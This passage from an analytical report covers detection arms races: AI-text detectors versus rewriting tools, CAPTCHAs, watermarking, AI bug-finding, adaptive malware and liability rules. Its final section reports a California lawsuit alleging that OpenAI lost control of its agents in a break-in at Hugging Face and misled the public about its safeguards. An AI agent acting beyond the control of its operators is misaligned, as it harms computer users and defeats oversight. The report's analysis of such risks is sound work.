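| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 1–3% | Almost none in long passages |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% | About 50% or more |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% | About 5%, up to 21% in short passages |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
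| | Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 3% | Over 96% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 15–16% | Over 96% |

Karr and colleagues' figures for human text cover only abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have helped write them. Their figures for undisguised AI text cover new abstracts that a model wrote from the article. Originality.ai's 37% comes from using one threshold for all writing. With a threshold tuned to each kind of writing, it missed less than 5%.

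A detector that wrongly flags none of 1,992 passages in a test could still have an actual false-positive rate as high as about 0.15%, or 14 in every 9,000 honest essays.

Results for rewritten text are much less stable. Wang and colleagues analysed the scores that seven commercial detectors gave in October 2026 to text from 11 commercial rewriters. On average, the detectors gave one tool's output a 96% chance of being human-written, but gave Undetectable AI's output only 13%. In Karr and colleagues' study, Undetectable AI had evaded both detectors almost every time. The two studies used different texts and detectors, and perhaps different versions of the tool, so both may be right.

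Detector companies respond by retraining their detectors. Staff at Pangram, one such company, found in *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) that many detectors failed on rewritten text, and they trained one that did not. Pangram says it has also built models that catch nearly all rewritten text but has not released them because they wrongly flag more human writing. Its later Pangram 4 catches 98.8% of text from 13 rewriters and wrongly flags about one human document in 24,000, according to company figures in eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*. An independent test, preferably on student essays, would be needed to confirm these figures.

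Detectors are therefore getting better at catching undisguised AI text. When a rewriting tool has disguised the text, success seems to depend on whether the detector or the rewriting tool was updated last, so a school cannot rely on a test that is even a few months old.

Buyers of rewriters also risk having details in their text changed or lost. Wang and colleagues checked whether the tools preserved numbers, names and quotations. Each tool changed or dropped at least one in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quotations were only sample phrases, but even excluding quotations, the range was 11–58%. With about 20 documents per tool, the differences between tools are uncertain.

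### Honest writers as customers

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 were written by AI. Its detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it flags 900 essays correctly and 90 wrongly. If the students who cheated then buy software that rewrites their essays and cuts the detection rate to 50%, the detector catches only 500 of them. It still wrongly flags 90 essays by other students, and these now make up 15% of all flags instead of 9%.

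Honest students who fear being accused of cheating may also buy the rewriter. Suppose 1,000 of them do, and the detector flags half of their rewritten essays, just as it flags half of the cheaters'.

| | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Honest share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses a rewriter | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| Cheats use one | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 1,000 honest students use one too | 500 | 580 | 54% |

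For those students, the rewriter raised the risk of a false accusation from 1% to 50%. It would help an honest student only if it got past the detector more than 99% of the time, and even Undetectable AI's best result in Karr and colleagues' study was 98.5%. Demand from honest students may therefore depend more on fear than on any benefit, unless their natural style sets off detectors unusually often.

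A careful student could scan an essay first and rewrite it only if the scan flags it. But the student's detector may disagree with the university's. Karr and colleagues measured agreement between the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was about 0.5 for ordinary text and 0.2 for rewritten text.

Using AI to polish one's own writing can also cause detectors to flag it. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of the 2013–15 abstracts. GPTZero then flagged 38% of them and Pangram 64%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. A student who pays for help with style may then want a second product to hide their use of the first. The risk of being flagged may depend on how heavy the editing is, since the model in this test could change much more than grammar. Pangram reports that its newest version labels 0.01% of lightly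 polished student writing as fully AI-generated.

Some people adapt to AI detectors without buying anything. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw changed her style after several detectors flagged a writing sample and she lost a possible job, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). McGraw says she wrote the sample without AI.

### Proving that a visitor is human

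Websites have been trying to keep programs out for longer. A CAPTCHA is meant to protect a website with a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines, such as reading distorted letters. Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who introduced the idea under that name in 2003, thought a CAPTCHA would be useful even if a program broke it, because that program would be an advance in AI.

AI programs eventually learned to solve CAPTCHAs. By 2014 Google's researchers had a program that read the hardest distorted text in the company's own CAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. Many websites switched to asking visitors to pick out pictures of traffic lights or buses, but *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner et al., 2024) reported a program that could solve all of those challenges. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023), 1,400 people tried several kinds. They read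 distorted text correctly 50–84% of the time, so making the puzzles harder would have shut out people before it stopped programs.

This race ended because human ability is fixed, so the tests could not keep getting harder. Websites now rely more on signs such as how visitors move the mouse, which device they use and past activity from their network address. Some may turn to proof of identity, such as World ID, though this must also keep up with synthetic faces. AI agents that book tickets for their owners make detection harder, because a website may want to admit some programs and block others.

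A broken CAPTCHA can still deter attackers by costing them money. If solving a puzzle costs a tenth of a cent, creating a million fake accounts costs $1,000. That would deter a spammer who expects to earn $500 from the accounts, but not one who expects to earn $5,000.

### Moderation and coded language

Spammers create new accounts on social platforms as fast as the platforms delete old ones. Facebook disabled 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.2 billion in the first quarter of 2019, yet it estimated that about 5% of its monthly active accounts were fake in both periods. Most of the extra accounts probably came from automated attacks that Facebook blocked within minutes, so users may not have noticed a difference.

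As with essays, a filter can lead people who have done nothing wrong to write evasively. On TikTok, many write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "suicide" because they believe the platform hides posts that contain those words. Some are trying to get harmful posts past the filter, but others want to talk about a friend's death or advertise a helpline. If the platform adds "unalive" to its list, both groups need another word.

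In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, relaxed some of its rules and cut back automatic enforcement, providing a rough test of what happens when a platform moderates less. It later reported that bullying and harassment had risen from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, while mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half. This is some evidence that the stricter system was doing less good than its removal counts suggested, although the comparison covers only one quarter and relies on Meta's own measurements.

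### Why email spam stayed tolerable

In 2004 Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. Twenty years later, the security company Kaspersky estimated that spam still made up 47% of all email, down from about 80% in 2011. Most people see little of it because their email provider filters it out. Spammers have kept adapting, but email has remained usable.

Even Li, who expects such races never to settle, lists spam filtering among the tasks that AI does reliably. Filters can be reliable while the race continues, because they only have to make spam unprofitable enough to keep it rare in people's inboxes.

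Spammers also earn very little from each message. Kanich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, took control of part of a spam network and found that about 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy led to 28 sales. If better filters had let through half as many emails, sales would probably have fallen to about 14. By contrast, a student who gets one AI essay past a detector gets the full benefit of the grade.

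Email filters have other advantages over essay detectors. A large provider can see when someone sends nearly the same message to a million people, and its users report spam that the filter misses. Mistakes are also easier to correct, since a recipient can retrieve a genuine email from the spam folder, while a falsely accused student may need months to clear their name. Language models could weaken the first advantage by making it easy to word every message differently.

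### Marking AI text at the source

Schools and platforms would need less detection if AI companies marked their own output. One method is a statistical watermark. Before the model picks each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model leans towards green words. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words. For a passage of n words with G green ones, the test is

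z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

An unmarked passage of 200 words should have about 100 green words. If it has 150, z is 7.1. A threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about one unmarked passage in 30,000, far fewer than in the essay example. The main weakness is rewriting. If another program replaces half the words at random, the passage will have about 125 green words and a z of 3.5, which is below the threshold. The watermark would still be detectable in a longer text.

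Companies also have a commercial reason not to use watermarks. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI had built a text watermark that was 99.9% effective but had not released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not.

With signed content records, a camera or an AI image generator attaches a record of how it made a file, along with a digital signature that breaks if anyone alters the file or the record. Adobe, Microsoft and others support a common standard for this called C2PA. The signature is very hard to forge, but taking a screenshot or uploading the file to some websites removes the record. A missing record is therefore not evidence either way about whether an image is genuine, at least until most genuine images carry one.

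Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required all companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it, as far as this is technically feasible. Because the duty applies to all providers, a company that marks its output is less likely to lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market a few more months. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

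The main weakness of the EU rules is that people who want to hide their use of AI can run an open-weight model privately and remove the marking. Rewriters also generate text, so their makers would seem to have to mark the output, which would defeat the tools' purpose. Sellers could argue that rewriters preserve meaning and so qualify for the Act's exemption, which covers tools that help with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's text or its meaning. The changed numbers and names that Wang and colleagues found would weaken that argument.

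## Whether AI bug-finding makes software safer

Repairing a software flaw removes it from every copy that gets the repair, whereas an AI detector that catches one student's essay does nothing about essays handed in later. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, AI tools could eventually find them all, and demand for the tools would shrink. But programmers keep adding flaws, and attackers can use each published repair to find the flaw in copies that nobody has updated. Researchers were debating twenty years ago whether the benefits of finding and repairing flaws outweigh these problems.

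### The case against looking

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, imagines a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw in a widely used program. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a repair, and attackers break into computers whose owners are slow to install it. Call the cost of these public attacks C₁. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may never be any attacks. But a criminal may find the same flaw and use it secretly for a while, at a cost of C₂, until somebody notices and the public attacks follow anyway. If p is the probability that a criminal rediscovers the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected cost only if

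p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₁

Suppose attacks after a flaw is made public would cost $10 million, and secret attacks before then would cost $2.5 million. Reporting the flaw is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone else would find it is above 80%. Rescorla argues that this chance cannot exceed the share of a program's flaws that anyone ever finds. If a program has 1,000 flaws and people find 50 of them during its lifetime, the chance is at most 5%, and the researcher should keep quiet.

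The argument therefore depends on how many flaws there are. If researchers were running out of flaws to find, they should find fewer each year in the same version of a program. Rescorla found no convincing sign of this in three of four operating systems, and the apparent decline in the fourth had other possible explanations.

The 5% limit assumes that people find flaws at random. A critic on a mailing list objected that different people tend to find the same flaws, and Rescorla (2004) agreed that this was an open question. AI probably strengthens the objection, since similar models tend to find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

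But AI may also raise the cost of public attacks by helping criminals turn a published fix into an attack sooner. If that cost doubles to $20 million in the example, the threshold for p rises from 80% to 89%. If automatic updates instead cut the cost to $2.5 million, the threshold falls to 50%. Rescorla's objection does not apply to flaws that a company finds before release, because no customer has the faulty version yet.

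### Old code that grew safer

Ozment and Schechter replied to Rescorla in *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years back to the version that introduced each one, and found that 87 were already in the first version they studied. People reported 39 of the 87 in the first two and a half years, 33 in the next two and a half and 15 in the last. The old code seemed to be running out of flaws, but slowly, since half of its flaws lasted at least 2.6 years.

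The main weakness, which Ozment and Schechter acknowledge, is that nobody recorded how hard people were searching. Reports would also fall if researchers lost interest in OpenBSD. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of repairs in the Mozilla and Tomcat software projects rose and fell with the number of people making them, which gives some reason to worry about this.

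*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, nevertheless reached a similar result. It followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine, and concluded that both had become more secure. It also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Old code can therefore improve while new code adds new flaws.

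### Adding flaws and removing them

Suppose programmers add 150 flaws a year to a large collection of software, and defenders remove 20% of the existing flaws each year. The number of flaws settles where the two balance, at 150 ÷ 0.2 = 750. AI could change both rates:

| | Flaws added a year | Share removed a year | Flaws in the long run | Flaws removed a year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
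| Before AI | 150 | 20% | 750 | 150 |
| AI only finds flaws | 150 | 40% | 375 | 150 |
| AI also writes code | 450 | 40% | 1,125 | 450 |

If AI doubles the removal rate and changes nothing else, the number of flaws eventually halves. If it also triples the number added, the software ends up with 50% more flaws. In the first year after both changes, defenders remove 300 flaws instead of 150, but the total still rises from 750 to 900. A company selling the bug-finder could truthfully advertise twice as many repairs while its customers' software gained flaws.

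In this example, AI makes software safer only if it raises the removal rate by a larger factor than it raises the number of new flaws. The labs affect both because they sell models that write code and models that check it. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, for instance, can run scheduled checks as customers change their code.

### How many flaws AI adds

Studies regularly find flaws in AI-written code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot 89 tasks in which a security mistake was likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable. Veracode, a security company that sells software for checking code for flaws, found that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a risk, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Veracode's figure a year earlier was 45%, so better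 coding models do not seem to have produced much safer code on its test.

These percentages do not show that AI writes worse code than people do, because people also make mistakes on tasks chosen for being easy to get wrong. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) compared 58 students, some of whom had an AI assistant. The students with AI introduced serious security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. The difference is small, but results from students using a 2022 assistant are a poor guide to the code of an AI agent that writes a whole program.

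The amount of code may matter more than its quality. If AI cuts the number of flaws per line by a quarter but leads companies to produce four times as much code, the number of new flaws triples, as in the third row of the table. Companies could offset this by using AI to check code before release. Anthropic expects such checks to make software far more secure in the end. It is not well measured across the industry how much the amount of code has risen or what share of new flaws these checks catch.

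### What Project Glasswing found

There is more evidence on bug removal, mostly from Anthropic. Its figures for Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, cover two very different groups. Partners such as Cisco and Microsoft look for bugs in their own software, while Anthropic looks for them in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

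The largest total comes from the partners, who verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic as quoted by The Hacker News. Anthropic surveyed only some of the partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. It gave no matching total for repairs, so the number of flaws fixed could be much lower than the number found.

Anthropic publishes more detail about open-source software. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

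| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009 of those, or 94%. Only 629 of the 37,966, under 2%, had led to a known repair.

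Maintainers repaired about three flaws a day between the two dates, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic's count misses some repairs, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. Still, the table shows little sign that repair is catching up with discovery.

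The 94% includes real flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Many flaws are also less serious than Claude's ratings suggest. Among flaws that had been rated by both Claude and maintainers in September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical in severity, and maintainers only 51.3%, according to Garrity.

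### A disputed count

Critics read these results as a failure. In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Five months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published that year. Attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck sells data on which flaws attackers use, so it benefits when customers conclude that most flaws do not matter.

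Part of the criticism seems mistaken. VulnCheck reports only 15 new repairs in about two months, from 202 to 217, because it relies on Anthropic's public ledger, a list of individual findings. Over roughly the same period, the total on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. Anthropic has not clearly reconciled the two counts, which makes both harder to trust. Anthropic defines duplicates as cases in which its own models reported the same bug twice, but VulnCheck takes a jump of more than 1,600 in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

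The comparison with all published flaws is also unfair to the partners, because outsiders cannot see what companies find in their own products and quietly repair (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). In Mosk's study, large technology firms with access disclosed far more flaws without becoming slower to fix them. Project Glasswing may therefore be working well at rich companies and badly in the volunteer projects those companies also depend on.

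The two attacks out of 442 flaws could mean that Anthropic mostly finds flaws that are useless to criminals, or that repairs arrived in time. Telling which would require knowing how often criminals use similar flaws that nobody has repaired.

### Work for volunteers

A company can have its own engineers fix the flaws an AI tool finds. In the three weeks after Claude Security's launch, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is more than 20 times the number of open-source patches known to have resulted from Anthropic's own search by late May. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies fixing their own code.

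Volunteer maintainers have to read each report, reproduce the problem, judge whether it matters, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing. Several told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. The average excludes unpatched flaws, including any that will take six months to fix, so the typical delay is probably much longer.

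Human checking slows Anthropic down too. In October it began offering projects a service that sends them the model's reports without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle and recommends the service for those that can keep up.

Sending maintainers unchecked bug reports is faster but leaves the checking to them. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program in which Mythos had earlier found one minor flaw, published their verdicts on 34 such reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. If each of the 25 assessed reports took two hours to check, the volunteers would have spent 50 hours to learn of six minor flaws.

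Anthropic has tried to pay for some of this extra work with a $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Money can pay for people to check reports, but a new helper may need months to learn a complicated program well enough to repair it safely.

### From a repair to an attack

Once a repair is public, attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time from a repair to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. These averages leave out the many flaws that nobody attacks. Most of the fall came before AI models were good at finding flaws, so AI is unlikely to have caused it, but AI could shorten the time further.

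An early study that Rescorla cites found that the total number of attacks on a flaw grew roughly with the square root of the time since its disclosure. If that pattern holds, half of the attacks in the first four weeks come in the first week. A company that installs every repair within a month would still be exposed to most of that month's attacks.

Anthropic usually publishes a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. It plans a 30-day period for serious flaws starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period gives criminals less time to find the same flaw before users learn of it, but it also raises the chance that the details are published before an overworked volunteer can fix the flaw.

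Installing patches quickly has its own risks. If each patch has a 0.5% chance of breaking something important, a company that installs ten a month has about a 5% chance of a serious fault that month, and one that installs fifty has about a 22% chance. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks in spring 2026 contained over five times as many patches as usual.

In November 2026, outages within a single week hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, but Microsoft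 said AI did not cause its own. The failures other than the NSA's are therefore poor evidence that AI bug-finding causes outages.

Repairs can also introduce new flaws. If one in ten repairs did so in the third case of the earlier example, the effective removal rate would fall from 40% to 36%, and the number of flaws would settle at 1,250 instead of 1,125.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Flaws in a cryptographic algorithm are especially hard to repair because thousands of programs may use it. Each maker has to replace the algorithm, and computers that exchange messages have to agree on the replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such flaws on 5 December 2026, after telling the US government, but did not name the algorithms. They said the flaws do not affect the newer US standards, which mathematicians designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards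 by mid-2027.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency, like the companies, saw no immediate threat.

The labs did not create the weaknesses in this case. But by Rescorla's reasoning, a weakness that nobody would ever have found does no harm, and finding it forces everyone to pay for a hurried replacement. That reasoning is weak here because two companies made such discoveries separately and a third presumably could too, although the labs have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Their announcement also falls between Rescorla's two options, since they withheld the methods but revealed to other researchers,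 and to criminals, that there is something to find.

### Malware that adapts

Fixing bugs takes so long that defenders also need to catch attackers who have already got in. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built malware that could change its behaviour, and a defence that tried to detect and stop it, in an isolated laboratory.

The malware completed its tasks without triggering any of four existing security systems. A new detector that looked for unusual behaviour caught it 93% of the time, with a false positive rate of just under 4%. A blacklist defence produced no alerts, so the malware was under no pressure to adapt. Once the defence began detecting malware by its behaviour, it eliminated all nine variants in one round. By the fourth generation, however, one variant survived all three of its runs and finished its tasks undetected.

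This is direct evidence of adaptation, and it suggests that an effective defence puts more pressure on attackers to change than an ineffective one does. But three successes out of three are consistent with a true survival rate as low as about 37%. One author built both the malware and the defence, and Luo notes that nobody has seen self-evolving malware succeed on a large scale outside a laboratory. Luo also expects defenders to have the advantage if they concentrate on stopping malware from spreading.

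### Data that would settle the question

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety without an estimate of how many remain. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. If the browser had 1,000 flaws to begin with, that was about 27% of them, but if it had 10,000, it was under 3%.

Researchers could estimate the total number of flaws in a program with a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams search the program independently. Suppose the first finds 60 flaws, the second finds 50, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are probably about a quarter of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 200. If both teams use similar models, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low, so their methods should be as different as possible.

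To avoid the weakness in the OpenBSD study, the teams would repeat the search every year with the same model and the same amount of computing. They would search each new release and one old version that receives only repairs. Finding fewer flaws each year in the old version would show that repairs were using up its supply of flaws. Results from the new releases would show whether programmers were adding flaws faster than defenders removed them, and records of who or what wrote each line would show how much AI contributed to the new flaws.

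Whether bug-finding reduces attacks needs a separate test. Anthropic cannot search every open-source project at once, so it could choose the order at random and compare break-ins through the projects it searched early with break-ins through those not yet searched. Each project would also need to record when it published a repair, when users installed it and when the first attack came. If the projects searched early had fewer break-ins over the next two years, finding flaws would be helping defenders more than attackers. If they had more, and most of the attacks came after a repair was published but before users installed it, spending money on faster installation would probably do more good than spending it on another search.

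## Rules that make sellers and platforms pay for losses

A company is more likely to pay for faster repairs or stricter fraud checks if it loses money without them. A bank that must refund its customers saves money when fraud falls, but a company that charges for each payment it screens gains nothing directly and may lose sales if its customers stop worrying about fraud. Liability rules can change these incentives by making firms pay for losses they could have prevented.

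### How liability changes the best choice

Suppose fraudsters take £10 million a year from a bank's customers. Warning messages would cost the bank £0.2 million a year and cut the losses to £9 million. Staff and software to hold suspicious payments would cost £3 million and cut the losses to £4 million. The bank's total yearly cost depends on how much it refunds:

| | Refunds nothing | Refunds half | Refunds everything |
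|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | £0 | £5.0m | £10.0m |
| Shows warnings | £0.2m | £4.7m | £9.2m |
| Holds suspicious payments | £3.0m | £5.0m | £7.0m |

The bank's cheapest option is to do nothing if it refunds no losses, to warn customers if it refunds half, and to hold payments if it refunds everything. The last column also shows the combined cost to the bank and its customers, so only full liability leads the bank to choose the option with the lowest combined cost.

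A company that sells fraud-detection software gets the same fee however well the software works. It would have a stronger reason to improve the software if it had to refund losses from fraudulent payments the software approved, and some companies that sell fraud filters to online shops already offer this guarantee. But a company that pays for missed fraud and not for wrongly blocked payments will tend to block too many honest customers' payments.

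Liability can also affect how well firms spend their money. Ross Anderson compared the United States, where banks had to prove the customer wrong about a disputed cash-machine withdrawal, with countries where customers had to prove that the withdrawal was not theirs. American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud. Anderson attributed this to carelessness among banks in the other countries, which could blame their customers.

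### Refunds for scam victims in Britain

The best recent test is a British rule on authorised push payment scams, in which victims send the money themselves. Since 7 October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund most of these losses, up to £85,000 per claim and usually within five business days. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were too careless, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it hard to protect themselves. The rule excludes transfers abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most payments between a customer's own accounts.

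Making receiving banks pay a share of refunds was the biggest change. Previously, a bank that closed fraudsters' accounts saved money mainly for other banks and their customers. Sending banks already had a voluntary refund code. Its members refunded 68% of losses in 2023, compared with 17% for other firms, excluding one that had its own guarantee.

Splitting the refund weakens each bank's incentive, as the middle column of the table shows. But only the sending bank can question the customer before the payment, and only the receiving bank can close the fraudster's account. If one of them paid the whole refund, the other would have little reason to act.

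The regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule's first year. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that scam losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred fell from £181 to £116, and the share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a refund rate of 88% over 18 months, but that figure excludes claims outside the rule.

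Every bank came under the rule at once, so the evaluation had no comparison group. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most where the rule cost firms most. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received, relative to their total payments, cut those rates by 52–94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of this could be chance, because a firm with an unusually bad 2023 would tend to improve anyway. But the worst firms' rates had been 25 to 40 times the best firms', which is hard to explain by one bad year. One firm told Frontier that the rule was the main reason for its investment in new controls, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast.

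Fraudsters seem to have adapted to the rule. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams. Losses on transfers abroad, which had been stable for several years, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, although that growth began well before the rule took effect.

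Frontier's estimates show how much the verdict depends on displacement:

| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in domestic scams | 73 |
| Extra costs for banks and payment firms | 44 to 56 |
| Net benefit | 17 to 29 |
| Likely further fall, in scams that victims have yet to report | 18 |
| Rise in scams abroad, if the rule caused all of it | 39 |
| Net benefit after both adjustments | −4 to 8 |

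If the rule caused all of the rise in scams abroad, displacement cancelled about half of the measured fall at home, and the rule's benefits roughly equalled its costs. Frontier expects the true result to be better, because AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud without the rule. The table also leaves out the distress avoided through fewer scams, which Frontier estimates fell by about 34,800 cases a year.

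More recently, banks' reported losses to these scams rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Some of these losses date from before the rule, because victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, and others come from transfers abroad. But each month, the reporting delay accounts for a smaller share of the total. If reported domestic losses are still rising at the end of 2027, it will probably be because the rule's effect has faded or because fraud has grown faster than the banks' defences.

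The rule also led payment firms to spend an estimated £31 million to £42 million more a year on detecting and preventing fraud. Most firms said it had sped up purchases they were already planning. The founder of one fraud technology company told Frontier that the rule was cited in pitches to investors. Sellers can therefore profit from liability as well as from fear, but a bank that pays for missed fraud has more reason to check whether a product works.

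### Platforms and the EU's payment reform

British banks complain that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. They say that two-thirds of push payment scams start on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). Frontier cites a similar but older figure of 69%, though those scams accounted for only 30% of the money lost. Scams that started with calls and texts accounted for another 31%. Platforms and phone companies pay none of the mandatory refunds, and platforms earn money when they sell advertisements to fake investment firms. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

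The European Union intends to make platforms pay in some cases. In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. A bank will have to refund a customer who was tricked by somebody posing as that bank, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks will also be liable if they lack proper fraud controls. A platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to repay banks that refunded the victims. Very large platforms will also have to check that advertisers of financial services have legal permission to sell them. Because of a transition period, most of these rules are unlikely to apply before late 2027.

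The refund right is narrower than Britain's because it does not cover every fake investment or seller. It is still a large change in a market where customers have borne most of these losses.

The platform rule rewards quick removal more than prevention. Suppose a fake advertisement defrauds 40 people before anyone reports it and 10 more before the platform removes it. The platform could owe money for the 10 but not the first 40, and the fraudster can post the advertisement again from another account. Checking advertisers in advance should do more to protect the first 40, at least when the scam involves financial services.

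### Software makers in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, they must also design their products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose are exempt.

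The Act makes software companies responsible for much of the repair work that AI bug-finding creates, but its fines go to governments rather than victims. The Act also requires regular security testing, so it will probably increase sales of bug-finding tools, including those sold by AI labs.

Victims can claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product must pay for harm the product causes, even if the maker was not negligent. A product can be defective because it lacks security updates, and the maker owes no less if a hacker exploited the flaw.

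The Directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a company's lost income or money stolen from a bank account. If attackers shut down a hospital through a defective program, an injured patient could claim compensation from the program's maker, but the hospital could not use the Directive to recover its lost revenue. The Directive therefore does not cover most of the losses that lead firms to buy security products.

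### Whether AI labs would pay for attacks

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company lost control of its agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes the externality argument that computer users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that the whole community shares.

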